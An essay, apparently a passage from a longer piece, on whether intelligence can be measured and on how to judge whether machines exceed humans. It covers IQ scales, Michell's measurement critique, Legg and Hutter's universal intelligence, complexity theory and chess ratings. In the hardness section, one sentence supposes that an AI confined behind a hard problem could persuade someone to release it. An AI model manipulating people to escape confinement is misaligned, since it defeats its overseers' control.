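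Whether g exists therefore depends on which explanation is correct. If there is one common cause, g exists as a thing. If Thomson was right, people differ in how many useful bonds they have, so g is real as a total, like a country's wealth. Under mutualism, g exists only as a summary. Psychologists have calculated g for over a century without settling this, which counts against the second step of the sceptical argument, that nobody can measure what nobody has defined. But a sceptic can fairly reply that calculating an index achieves less than measuring an actual thing.

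### What the scores predict

IQ scores are stable and predict a good deal. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, about half of the variance in scores persists from age 11 to about age 80. Another article in the magazine reports that intelligence in youth predicts mortality as strongly as any traditional medical risk factor.

The link with school results is closer. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) pooled 240 samples with about 105,000 participants and estimated a correlation of 0.54, which means intelligence accounts for about 29 per cent of the differences in grades. That is a large effect for psychology, but an expected one, because Binet designed the original test to find children who would struggle at school and later tests were built on it. Education also affects IQ. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*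 (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) found that an extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points.

Psychologists disagree more about how well IQ predicts job performance. For decades textbooks gave the correlation with general mental ability as 0.51, but much of that figure came from a statistical correction. Employers have performance ratings only for the people they hired. If they hired high scorers, the range of scores is narrow, which lowers the observed correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had made large adjustments to studies of existing staff, where the narrowing is usually slight. They estimated the correlation at 0.31. Sackett and others later put it at about 0.22,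 using studies from this century. Critics of the 2022 paper replied that leaving out the correction will often understate the correlation.

The difference is large, since a test with a correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26 per cent of the variation in performance, and one with a correlation of 0.31 accounts for 10 per cent. But the dispute is about hiring practices and statistics, and neither side needs to define intelligence to argue its case.

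### IQ 200, IQ 300 and IQ 6,455

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", because the score was originally a ratio. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This formula doesn't work for adults because, if mental age stops rising at fourteen, an average forty-year-old would have an IQ of 35.

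Modern tests use a norm-referenced score instead, one that states a person's position within a reference population. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people and works out what share of them each raw score beats. A bell curve converts that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, z, and the IQ is:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Scores follow a bell curve because the publisher makes them do so. The curve also fixes how rare each score should be:

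| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.33 | about 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

Among the world's roughly eight billion people, probably nobody ranks high enough to have an IQ of 200, and nobody could rank high enough for 300 in any human population that has existed or could exist. The scale becomes unreliable well below these scores, because a reference sample of 2,000 people should contain only one person above about 149, and anything higher relies on the assumed shape of the curve. The performance needed for an IQ of 100 has also changed, because average performance rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century and publishers kept resetting the average to 100.

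If a machine beats everybody in the sample, the share of people below it is 100 per cent. The bell curve has no finite z for that share, so the formula gives no IQ. Two machines that both get every question right tie, even if one is far more capable. Adding machines to the reference population would not help either. If a company added ten billion copies of a good model, almost every human's IQ would fall, although no human had become worse at anything.

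A machine that scores within the human range raises a different problem. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. If the monitor reads zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. A test can compare two groups only if it has what psychologists call measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the usual model, a taker's score on item i is:

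Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is the item's loading on it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. The comparison fails if α or λ differs between the groups. Recalling a string of digits backwards is a useful item for people because it strains their memory, and it loads on g. A computer can reverse a million digits with a one-line program, so the item may reveal almost nothing about what else the computer can do. Sühr and colleagues give a real example from personality tests. Some language models keep choosing the same answer, and because many questionnaires reverse the scoring of certain questions, these models come out with moderate, human-looking personalities.

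One explanation of g is that human abilities correlate because they help one another develop during childhood. If so, we should not expect the same correlations in a system trained differently, and its score on one kind of problem would be a poor guide to its scores on others.

Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to spread the warnings the sceptics dismiss. He wrote that if somebody established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might even have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, since it might consist of special-purpose programs for solving test questions. By the formula, its score would be 424 standard deviations above the mean, but that precision would be of no use. Bostrom still thought that a superintelligence was possible and dangerous, and he described it by what it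 could accomplish, for example in strategy or hacking, rather than by IQ.

The trait that IQ tests pick out might still continue past the human range, even though the score does not. Someone could invent a "height quotient" for men, with a mean of 100 and 15 points for each standard deviation of about seven centimetres. A five-metre giraffe would have a height quotient of nearly 800, which is meaningless as a rank among men, but the giraffe would still be five metres tall. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and that a person with the favourable version of every one might be 100 standard deviations above average. He admitted that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range, but his claim was about the ability itself. It assumes that the variants' effects would keep adding up far beyond any combination yet observed.

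We can convert the giraffe's height quotient into metres, which do not depend on any population. Some mental tests also have natural units, such as digits recalled or milliseconds taken to respond, and those scales can extend upwards without trouble. But nobody has a rule for combining them into an amount of intelligence outside the range in which they correlate. Such a rule would also assume that an amount of intelligence exists, which one psychologist has spent decades disputing.

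### Order and quantity

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that anyone who wants to measure an attribute has two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task is to devise a procedure for estimating it, which makes sense only if the scientific task has succeeded. In his view, psychologists took up the instrumental task without first doing the scientific one.

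Michell uses "quantity" to mean something whose values can be added as well as ordered. The difference between two lengths is itself a length, and a long rod can be as long as two shorter ones laid end to end, whichever comes first. Abilities may not be like this. A pupil who knows algebra is ahead of one who knows only arithmetic, but that may be because they know a different kind of thing, not more of the same thing. Michell accepts that all the evidence that temperature is a quantity is indirect, and he would accept indirect evidence for intelligence too.

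According to Michell, psychologists had neglected the scientific task since Gustav Fechner founded quantitative psychology in 1860, and Stevens later made the neglect look legitimate. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule, and under that definition any scoring rule measures something. Michell looked up definitions of measurement in 44 psychology books at a European university. Thirty-nine used a version of Stevens's formula, and none came close to the physicist's idea of measurement as the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. Michell also does not accept successful prediction as a substitute. If test A predicts success in a training course, one possible explanation is that A measures an ability, but there are others.

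Michell's language grew stronger over time. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he complains that psychometricians rarely question the premise that what they measure is a quantity. His *Thorndike's Credo* (2020) takes its title from a maxim of Edward Thorndike: "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured". Michell considers this bad metaphysics. He calls the inference that whatever has an order must also be a quantity the "psychometrician's fallacy".

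The argument has now reached the debate about AI. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay of 2 December, Brock (2026) declines to define intelligence. He makes what he calls a narrower complaint, that nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts. His targets include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". That claim only makes sense on a scale with equal intervals. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of hardness, whose steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

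Brock's comparison is a good one, but it also counts against the claim in his title. Mineralogists can say "four times as hard" only because they have other ways of measuring hardness. Hardness may therefore be a quantity, at least under those other methods, even though the Mohs numbers are ordinal. Likewise, an ordinal scale for intelligence leaves open whether intelligence is a quantity. Brock's complaint counts against anyone who speaks of intelligence growing linearly or doubling, but much less against someone who says only that one system is more capable than another.

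In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a method, conjoint measurement, that could settle such questions without laying anything end to end. It looks at how two attributes trade off against each other. Suppose three groups of people try three items, with these success rates:

| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Middling group | 70% | 40% | 25% |
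| Strong group | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Stronger groups do better on every item, and every group does worse on harder items. The middling group does better on the hard item (25) than the weak group does on the medium one (20), so the step up in ability outweighs the step up in difficulty. The same is true of the next step, since the strong group does better on the medium item (75) than the middling group does on the easy one (70). If ability and difficulty came in amounts that simply offset each other, the two steps in ability together would outweigh the two steps in difficulty, and the strong group would do better on the hard item than the weak group does on the easy one. But the strong group scores 50 on the hard item, and the weak group scores 60 on the easy one. No such amounts fit this table, so a test's results can be perfectly ordered without showing that ability is a quantity.

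Michell thinks this theory is perhaps the most important development in its field since 1901, and complains that psychologists have barely used it. The psychologist Norman Cliff blamed the neglect mainly on the difficult mathematics, the lack of striking results and the problem of error in real data.

Defenders of testing reply that they have been doing something close to it all along. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability P, where:

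ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. With one more unit of ability the chance is 73 per cent, and with two it is 88. Ability and difficulty offset each other exactly as conjoint measurement requires, so the figures in the table above could not have come from this model. Testers regularly check whether their data fit the model, and when the data fit, θ has equal intervals. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004) that models of this family do test whether an attribute is quantitative, though only together with the models' other assumptions. AI researchers now fit such models to benchmark results.

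Michell answered with what he called the Rasch paradox. If people made no random errors, everyone would solve every item below their ability and fail every item above it, and the results would give only an order. The equal intervals therefore seem to come from the error, and it is strange that a more precise test should contain less information about distance. The objection is serious, but it does not show that the intervals are false, because how error falls off with difficulty could itself be evidence about ability.

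Even a good fit would not solve the extrapolation problem. A person or machine that solves every item has no finite θ, just as it has no finite IQ. Testers can fix this by adding harder items, as long as someone can write them and check the answers.

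## Universal intelligence: an exact definition that cannot settle the ranking

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that would always have harder items, because its items are all the environments a computer could simulate. They distilled the definitions they had collected into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

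### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. Its environment repeatedly sends it an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain a goal to a rat but can reward the right behaviour. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. An agent should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

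Success is the total reward an agent can expect. In a game that never ends, that total can be infinite, so researchers usually give later rewards less weight. But an agent whose rewards lose 5 per cent of their value each turn has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and no particular rate is the right one. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a rate by allowing only environments whose rewards never total more than 1.

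There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Simpler ones get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People follow this principle when they continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth.

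The finished measure, which they call universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards total at most 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. An irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself.
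- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

K also depends on the choice of reference machine, which the formula does not show. The reference machine is the imaginary general-purpose computer that runs the programs. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another.

### A scale with a top

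The formula settles some cases on which the experts' definitions conflicted. Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. The learner gains some reward in a great many environments, so it scores higher. By the same reasoning, a rat that learns a maze should be more intelligent than a chess program that never improves.

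No human appears in the definition. Unlike an IQ, an agent's Υ does not depend on how anyone else performs. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, differences in score are differences in weighted reward, so they mean something. The scale also has a top. Hutter had already defined an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score:

1. It starts with every computable environment, weighted by simplicity.
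2. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them best.
3. It works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

An agent's distance from the top of the scale is then Υ(AIXI) − Υ(π). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the score as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and argues that this removes the need for exact thresholds. That is reasonable for a concept without sharp boundaries, but nobody knows where people are on the scale, so we can't say how far a machine is beyond them.

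Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention an experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small artificial environments. They suspect the random structure of those environments suited the algorithm. An algorithm that nobody would call superhuman might therefore outscore humans.

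A large difference in practical ability can also produce only a tiny difference in score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, an agent that went from losing every game to winning every game would gain at most 2^(−1000) from chess, or about 10^(−301).

### Why nobody can calculate it, and why the machine matters

Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish running. So no general procedure can compute K, and neither Υ nor AIXI is computable.

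Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Kelvin likewise based a temperature scale on a perfect engine that nobody could build. But he and Joule could estimate how far an air thermometer departed from that scale, and nobody has a comparable estimate for any test of universal intelligence.

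The reference machine causes a different kind of trouble, because it can change who is ahead. Suppose that there are only two environments and two agents:

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

On a machine that describes environment 1 in one bit and environment 2 in two, A scores 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.55 and leads. On a machine that reverses the two lengths, B leads, although neither agent has changed. A leads only if environment 1 has more than 7/6 the weight of environment 2. Adding one bit to an environment's description halves its weight, so a one-bit change can reverse the ranking.

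Kolmogorov complexity itself depends much less on the machine. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. A hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is billions of bits, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

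Some critics object to the weights regardless of which machine is used to set them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any set of weights assumes that adding up performances in different environments is meaningful, as does any average of AI benchmarks. The formula produces an amount because its designers decided that rewards from different environments add up, so Michell's question of whether intelligence comes in amounts at all is still open.

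### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how much damage a bad choice of machine can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied universal priors, which are sets of weights that give every computable environment at least some weight. They proved that:

- for any universal prior, there is another such that an AIXI built with the second scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score under the first;
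- for any AIXI, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost 0 while the best agents score almost 1;
- for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost the maximum.

The proof that an AIXI can score almost 0 is short. It uses an environment in which one of two possible first actions brings full reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Whichever action AIXI takes first, the environment can be designed so that this action brings no reward.

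An AIXI agent can also do badly because of its own prior. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed routine but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI agent with this prior follows the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, so it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent sometimes explore other actions can alleviate such failures. Exploration helps the agent learn, but somebody still has to choose the weights used to score it.

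These theorems show that bad priors exist, but not that two sensible machines would disagree about any particular pair of agents. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

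Dominance cannot replace weights as a way to rank agents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two agents behave differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. Even a superintelligence would do worse than an inert object in an environment that rewards doing nothing. A claim that a machine exceeds people at everything therefore has to refer to a limited range of tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is limited in this way, since it covers only domains "of interest".

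### A version that runs

Legg also worked with Joel Veness to turn the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They created environments by generating random programs in a tiny language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces random values. Short programs come up more often this way, which gives them more weight without anyone having to calculate K. To deal with programs that never finish, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

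For most agents the researchers drew 10,000 samples. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the order they expected, from random behaviour through several standard learning algorithms to MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly, so the ranking depends partly on how much time the tester allows. Small changes to the language made little difference.

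Early thermometer makers also checked their instruments against what people already believed. Regnault went further and compared instruments with one another. The equivalent for universal intelligence would be to build several very different reference machines and see whether they rank the same agents alike. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had tried only one reference machine, and called for others.

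### Newer definitions and Carnap's criteria

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) argues that Legg and Hutter's definition supplies no concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. Legg and Hutter deliberately weighted environments by complexity, not difficulty. A very complex environment is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Several researchers have since proposed definitions with different starting points.

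The best known is by François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand, their skill is equal but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test for this efficiency.

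*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate more examples of a concept from given ones. A system is ε-intelligent about a concept if every judge in a chosen group gives its examples and the originals average scores that differ by at most ε. Suppose a judge gives real frames from a film studio an average authenticity score of 0.90 and a machine's imitations 0.85. If no other judge's scores differ by more than 0.05, the machine is 0.05-intelligent about that studio's style.

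Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description:

I = log N / C

A multiplication table needs more storage for every new product, so its density falls as it grows. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe and works for numbers of any length. Two n-digit numbers have about 10²ⁿ possible inputs, so the density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit in this way, and otherwise it is only memorising or computing.

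Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. If two people foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, a definition based on prediction alone would rate them equally.

Exactness, one of Carnap's four criteria for a replacement concept, is a problem for all of these definitions. Just as universal intelligence requires a choice of reference machine, Choi's definition is exact only after someone has chosen a subject and a level of description, and Ng's only after someone has chosen a concept and a group of judges. Chen offers no rule for combining prediction with benefit, and accepts that what counts as a benefit depends partly on beliefs and desires. Chollet's definition has difficulty when learning curves cross. In Chen's example, one student learns faster up to 90 per cent mastery and another learns faster after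 that, so who is more intelligent depends on where the tester stops.

Carnap also wanted a new definition to stay close to ordinary usage, and all of these definitions depart from it in some way. Ng counts a species that produces offspring as intelligent. Choi's density ranks special-purpose devices above general ones, so a multiplication program scores higher than a brain at multiplication even if both give the same answers. Chen objects that children often learn faster than adults, so Chollet's definition would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also objects that machines already learn hundreds of thousands of items quickly, but this is weaker, since a system that needs so many examples may learn little from each one even if it learns a lot per hour.

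Researchers disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition. Legg and Hutter think it does not. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Choi's formula would give the rat the higher score. The two sides may be measuring different things. Choi treats the measures as complementary, and Ng regards efficiency in Chollet's sense as a separate dimension from the quality of the results.

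The remaining criterion is usefulness for finding laws. Legg and Hutter's definition has at least supported theorems, though the best-known ones concern the definition's own limits. The definitions of 2025 and 2026 are too new to judge. Carnap mentioned psychologists who defined a concept exactly by describing a test but later dropped it because the expected laws never appeared.

None of the new definitions can be used to measure how far a machine has exceeded people. Choi's criterion classifies the human brain, a language model and an addition program all as systems that know. Ng points out that judges cannot verify performance more finely than their own margin of error, so human judges could not confirm the quality of work far beyond them. According to Chen, Chollet wants to measure progress specifically against human intelligence, which gives up the independence from humans that Legg and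 Hutter wanted.

### Hard problems as a ceiling

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, would drop the search for a definition. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Pebblebed, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, so arguments about superintelligence rest on intuition. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Leike and Hutter proved theorems about a formal version of intelligence. Adams could reply that a measure that can rate an agent as highly intelligent for doing nothing does not capture what anyone means by "intelligence".

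The technical notion Adams recommends comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size, whatever the method. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is hard in this sense. No known method is efficient for every list, and none exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly all specialists believe. It states, roughly, that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Adams concludes that no machine could have the godlike powers assumed in many warnings, because it would face the same hard problems as people. Engineers could also use such problems to confine an AI, as cryptographers already use them to stop attackers.

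One exact method for the round trip takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which would take a person 13 years at one step a second. A computer a billion times faster would need less than half a second. In 13 years, it could solve the problem for 47 cities by the same method. So Adams is right that hard problems turn an enormous advantage in speed into a modest gain, in this case 27 cities. But the computer still far outperforms the person, and the theory sets no limit on how far below the ceiling people are.

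Hardness in this sense also concerns worst cases and exact answers. Many real cases are easier, and in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. A delivery company needs only a good route, not the shortest one. Cryptography requires problems that are hard in typical cases, and P ≠ NP would not guarantee that such problems exist. An attacker can also avoid solving the problem by stealing a key, and an AI confined behind a hard problem might similarly persuade someone to let it out.

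Adams also argues that drastic measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should rest on a theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory. It is fair to ask for strong evidence before taking such measures, but people do not usually require a theorem before they act against a danger. They act against pandemics, for example, without one.

Chess shows most clearly that machines can outperform people even at a hard problem. Theorists have proved that no efficient method can find perfect moves on boards of every size, but programs still beat the best human players because they only need to play better than their opponents to win.

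## Chess engines, and exceeding humans without a common scale

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier by 4 to 2, and some people thought the conditions of the rematch had favoured the computer. Three matches between other programs and leading players in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match since. A chess program on a phone can now beat the strongest players in the world.

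People can say that machines exceed humans at chess without first defining chess ability. Players still argue about how much of it is calculation, memory for openings or a feeling for good positions, and someone can be brilliant in attack but clumsy in the endgame. The rules define only what counts as a win, but that is enough to find out which of two players is better by having them play each other. Step 3 of the sceptical argument is therefore false for this one skill.

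People can tell who is better at chess from match results, without ratings to supply the missing definition. Chess had world champions from 1886, more than seventy years before the modern rating system.

### What a chess rating measures

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master in the United States, designed the system that most chess organisations use. It predicts the score of player A against player B from the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

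E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

E is A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each expect 0.5. If A leads by 400 rating points, E is 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. If A leads by 800, it is 1 / (1 + 1/100), or about 0.99. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten.

After a game, player A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, usually 10 for top players. With K at 10, beating someone rated 400 points lower raises A's rating by about 0.9 of a point, and losing to them lowers it by about 9. Beating someone 800 points lower should add only 0.1. But the international chess federation, FIDE, used to treat every lead above 400 as if it were 400, so top players could gain 0.8 of a point for each win against much weaker opponents.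 FIDE acted against this in 2025. Chess.com's *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) covers the ratings for November of that year.

Only differences between ratings have meaning. If FIDE added 1,000 points to every player's rating, every prediction would stay the same, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. The differences are meaningful if the formula fits the results. If A scores ten points for every one of B's, and B scores ten for every one of C's, the formula predicts that A will score a hundred for every one of C's, and a long enough match between A and C could prove it wrong. The formula would fail for rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock, and no three ratings can describe that. Chess results fit the formula well enough for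 the ratings to be useful.

The formula is the same as Rasch's model of mental tests, with an opponent in place of the test question. One unit on Rasch's scale equals about 174 Elo points. Testers have to write harder questions for someone who solves them all, but a chess player only needs a stronger opponent, which can be another program. The Stockfish developers released version 19 of their chess engine in September 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, which gives an expected score of about 0.56. They measured the gain by having the two versions play each other, and no human could have served as the opponent.

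### Two pools of players

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen leads the human list with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, so Carlsen should score about 52 per cent against either of them. Stockfish has about 3650 points on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who run games between engines. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's gives a gap of about 846 points. With that gap, Carlsen could expect about three draws and no wins in 200 games.

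The subtraction isn't really legitimate, because the two lists have no common zero. Ratings in a pool depend only on games within that pool, and engines rarely play rated games against people. Ratings aren't directly comparable even between lists of engines. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. The level of each list is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Stockfish is 264 points weaker in the second variant. Another engine, Dragon 3.3, is 95 points behind Stockfish on both lists. Halogen 16 is 198 points behind on the first list and 121 on the second, but these are different games, and an engine may be better at one of them.

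Hobbyists have tried to link the pools. One contributor to a forum discussion, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, uses this rule of thumb:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

It converts Stockfish's 3650 to 3395 and cuts the lead over Carlsen to 591 rating points, at which he would score about three points in 100 games. The factor of 0.70 means that a one-point difference between engines counts for less than a one-point difference between people. But nobody can check the rule at Stockfish's level, and another contributor notes that people can use special strategies against computers, whose effect is hard to estimate. Computer Chess Index (2026), a separate rating project, has a similar formula for converting its engine ratings to ratings on the website Lichess, but warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

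The Stockfish developers compared their program with the human champion without using ratings. They estimated that version 11, released in 2020, would be on a par with him if he had a thousand times as much thinking time, for example two hours to the program's seven seconds or so. This was only an estimate, but a match with those time limits could test it.

So the size of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is uncertain by hundreds of points, but nobody doubts which of them is ahead.

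### From one game to many tasks

Chess engines exceed people at chess and can do almost nothing else. A claim that a machine exceeds people in general has to cover many tasks, and these have no common unit. For example, there is no known way to convert Elo points into correct diagnoses.

Dominance doesn't require a common unit. One system only has to match the other on every task and beat it on at least one. Here are invented results for three systems on four tasks:

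| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rating, all on one list | 2400 | 2100 | 1500 |
| Translation errors per 1,000 words | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Correct diagnoses out of 100 | 88 | 88 | 93 |
| Minutes to plan a delivery round | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A dominates B. It wins at chess, makes fewer errors, plans faster and ties on diagnosis. C is incomparable with A, because it is better at diagnosis and worse at everything else. C is also incomparable with B, because it is better at diagnosis and plans faster but is worse at chess and translation. Ranking C against the other two requires deciding how much weight to give diagnosis relative to chess or translation, as anyone who creates a single overall score must do.

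Dominance only needs an ordinal scale for each task, so A would still dominate B if we replaced the error counts with grades from "poor" to "excellent". The table shows that A is ahead of B, but dominance doesn't define an overall distance between them.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. Suppose two systems are equally good overall and a fair coin decides which is better at each task. The chance that one of them leads on all four of four tasks is 1 in 8. With twenty tasks, it is 1 in 524,288. So if one system leads on every task in a long, varied list, its lead is unlikely to be luck and is strong evidence that it is better in some broad sense.

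### "Virtually all domains of interest"

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is close to dominance but more lenient. Strict dominance would be too fragile a test. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of beating people at each of a thousand independent tasks, it would lose about ten, and its chance of winning all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. It would be unreasonable to deny that such a machine is superintelligent because people still beat it at a few tasks, and the word "virtually" allows for those exceptions.

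But "virtually all" requires counting domains, and the count depends on how people divide them. A machine that beat everyone at everything except nursing and teaching small children would be behind in two domains out of perhaps several hundred, but those two would make up a much larger share if domains were weighted by hours of human work. Having to choose a way of counting brings back some of the arbitrary weighting that dominance was meant to avoid. The choice matters in borderline cases, but much less when a machine leads on nearly everything however people divide the domains.

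The phrase "of interest" is there because some tasks need no intelligence. A rock is better than any person at staying still, so if staying still is on the list, neither a human nor a machine with moving parts dominates a rock. Bostrom's definition excludes staying still because it is not cognitive performance and few people care about it. Choosing the cognitive tasks requires some idea of intelligence, but not a definition. Without agreeing on where the boundary lies, people can agree that diagnosis belongs on the list and staying still does not. Thorndike expected psychologists to agree on about ninety per cent of such cases.

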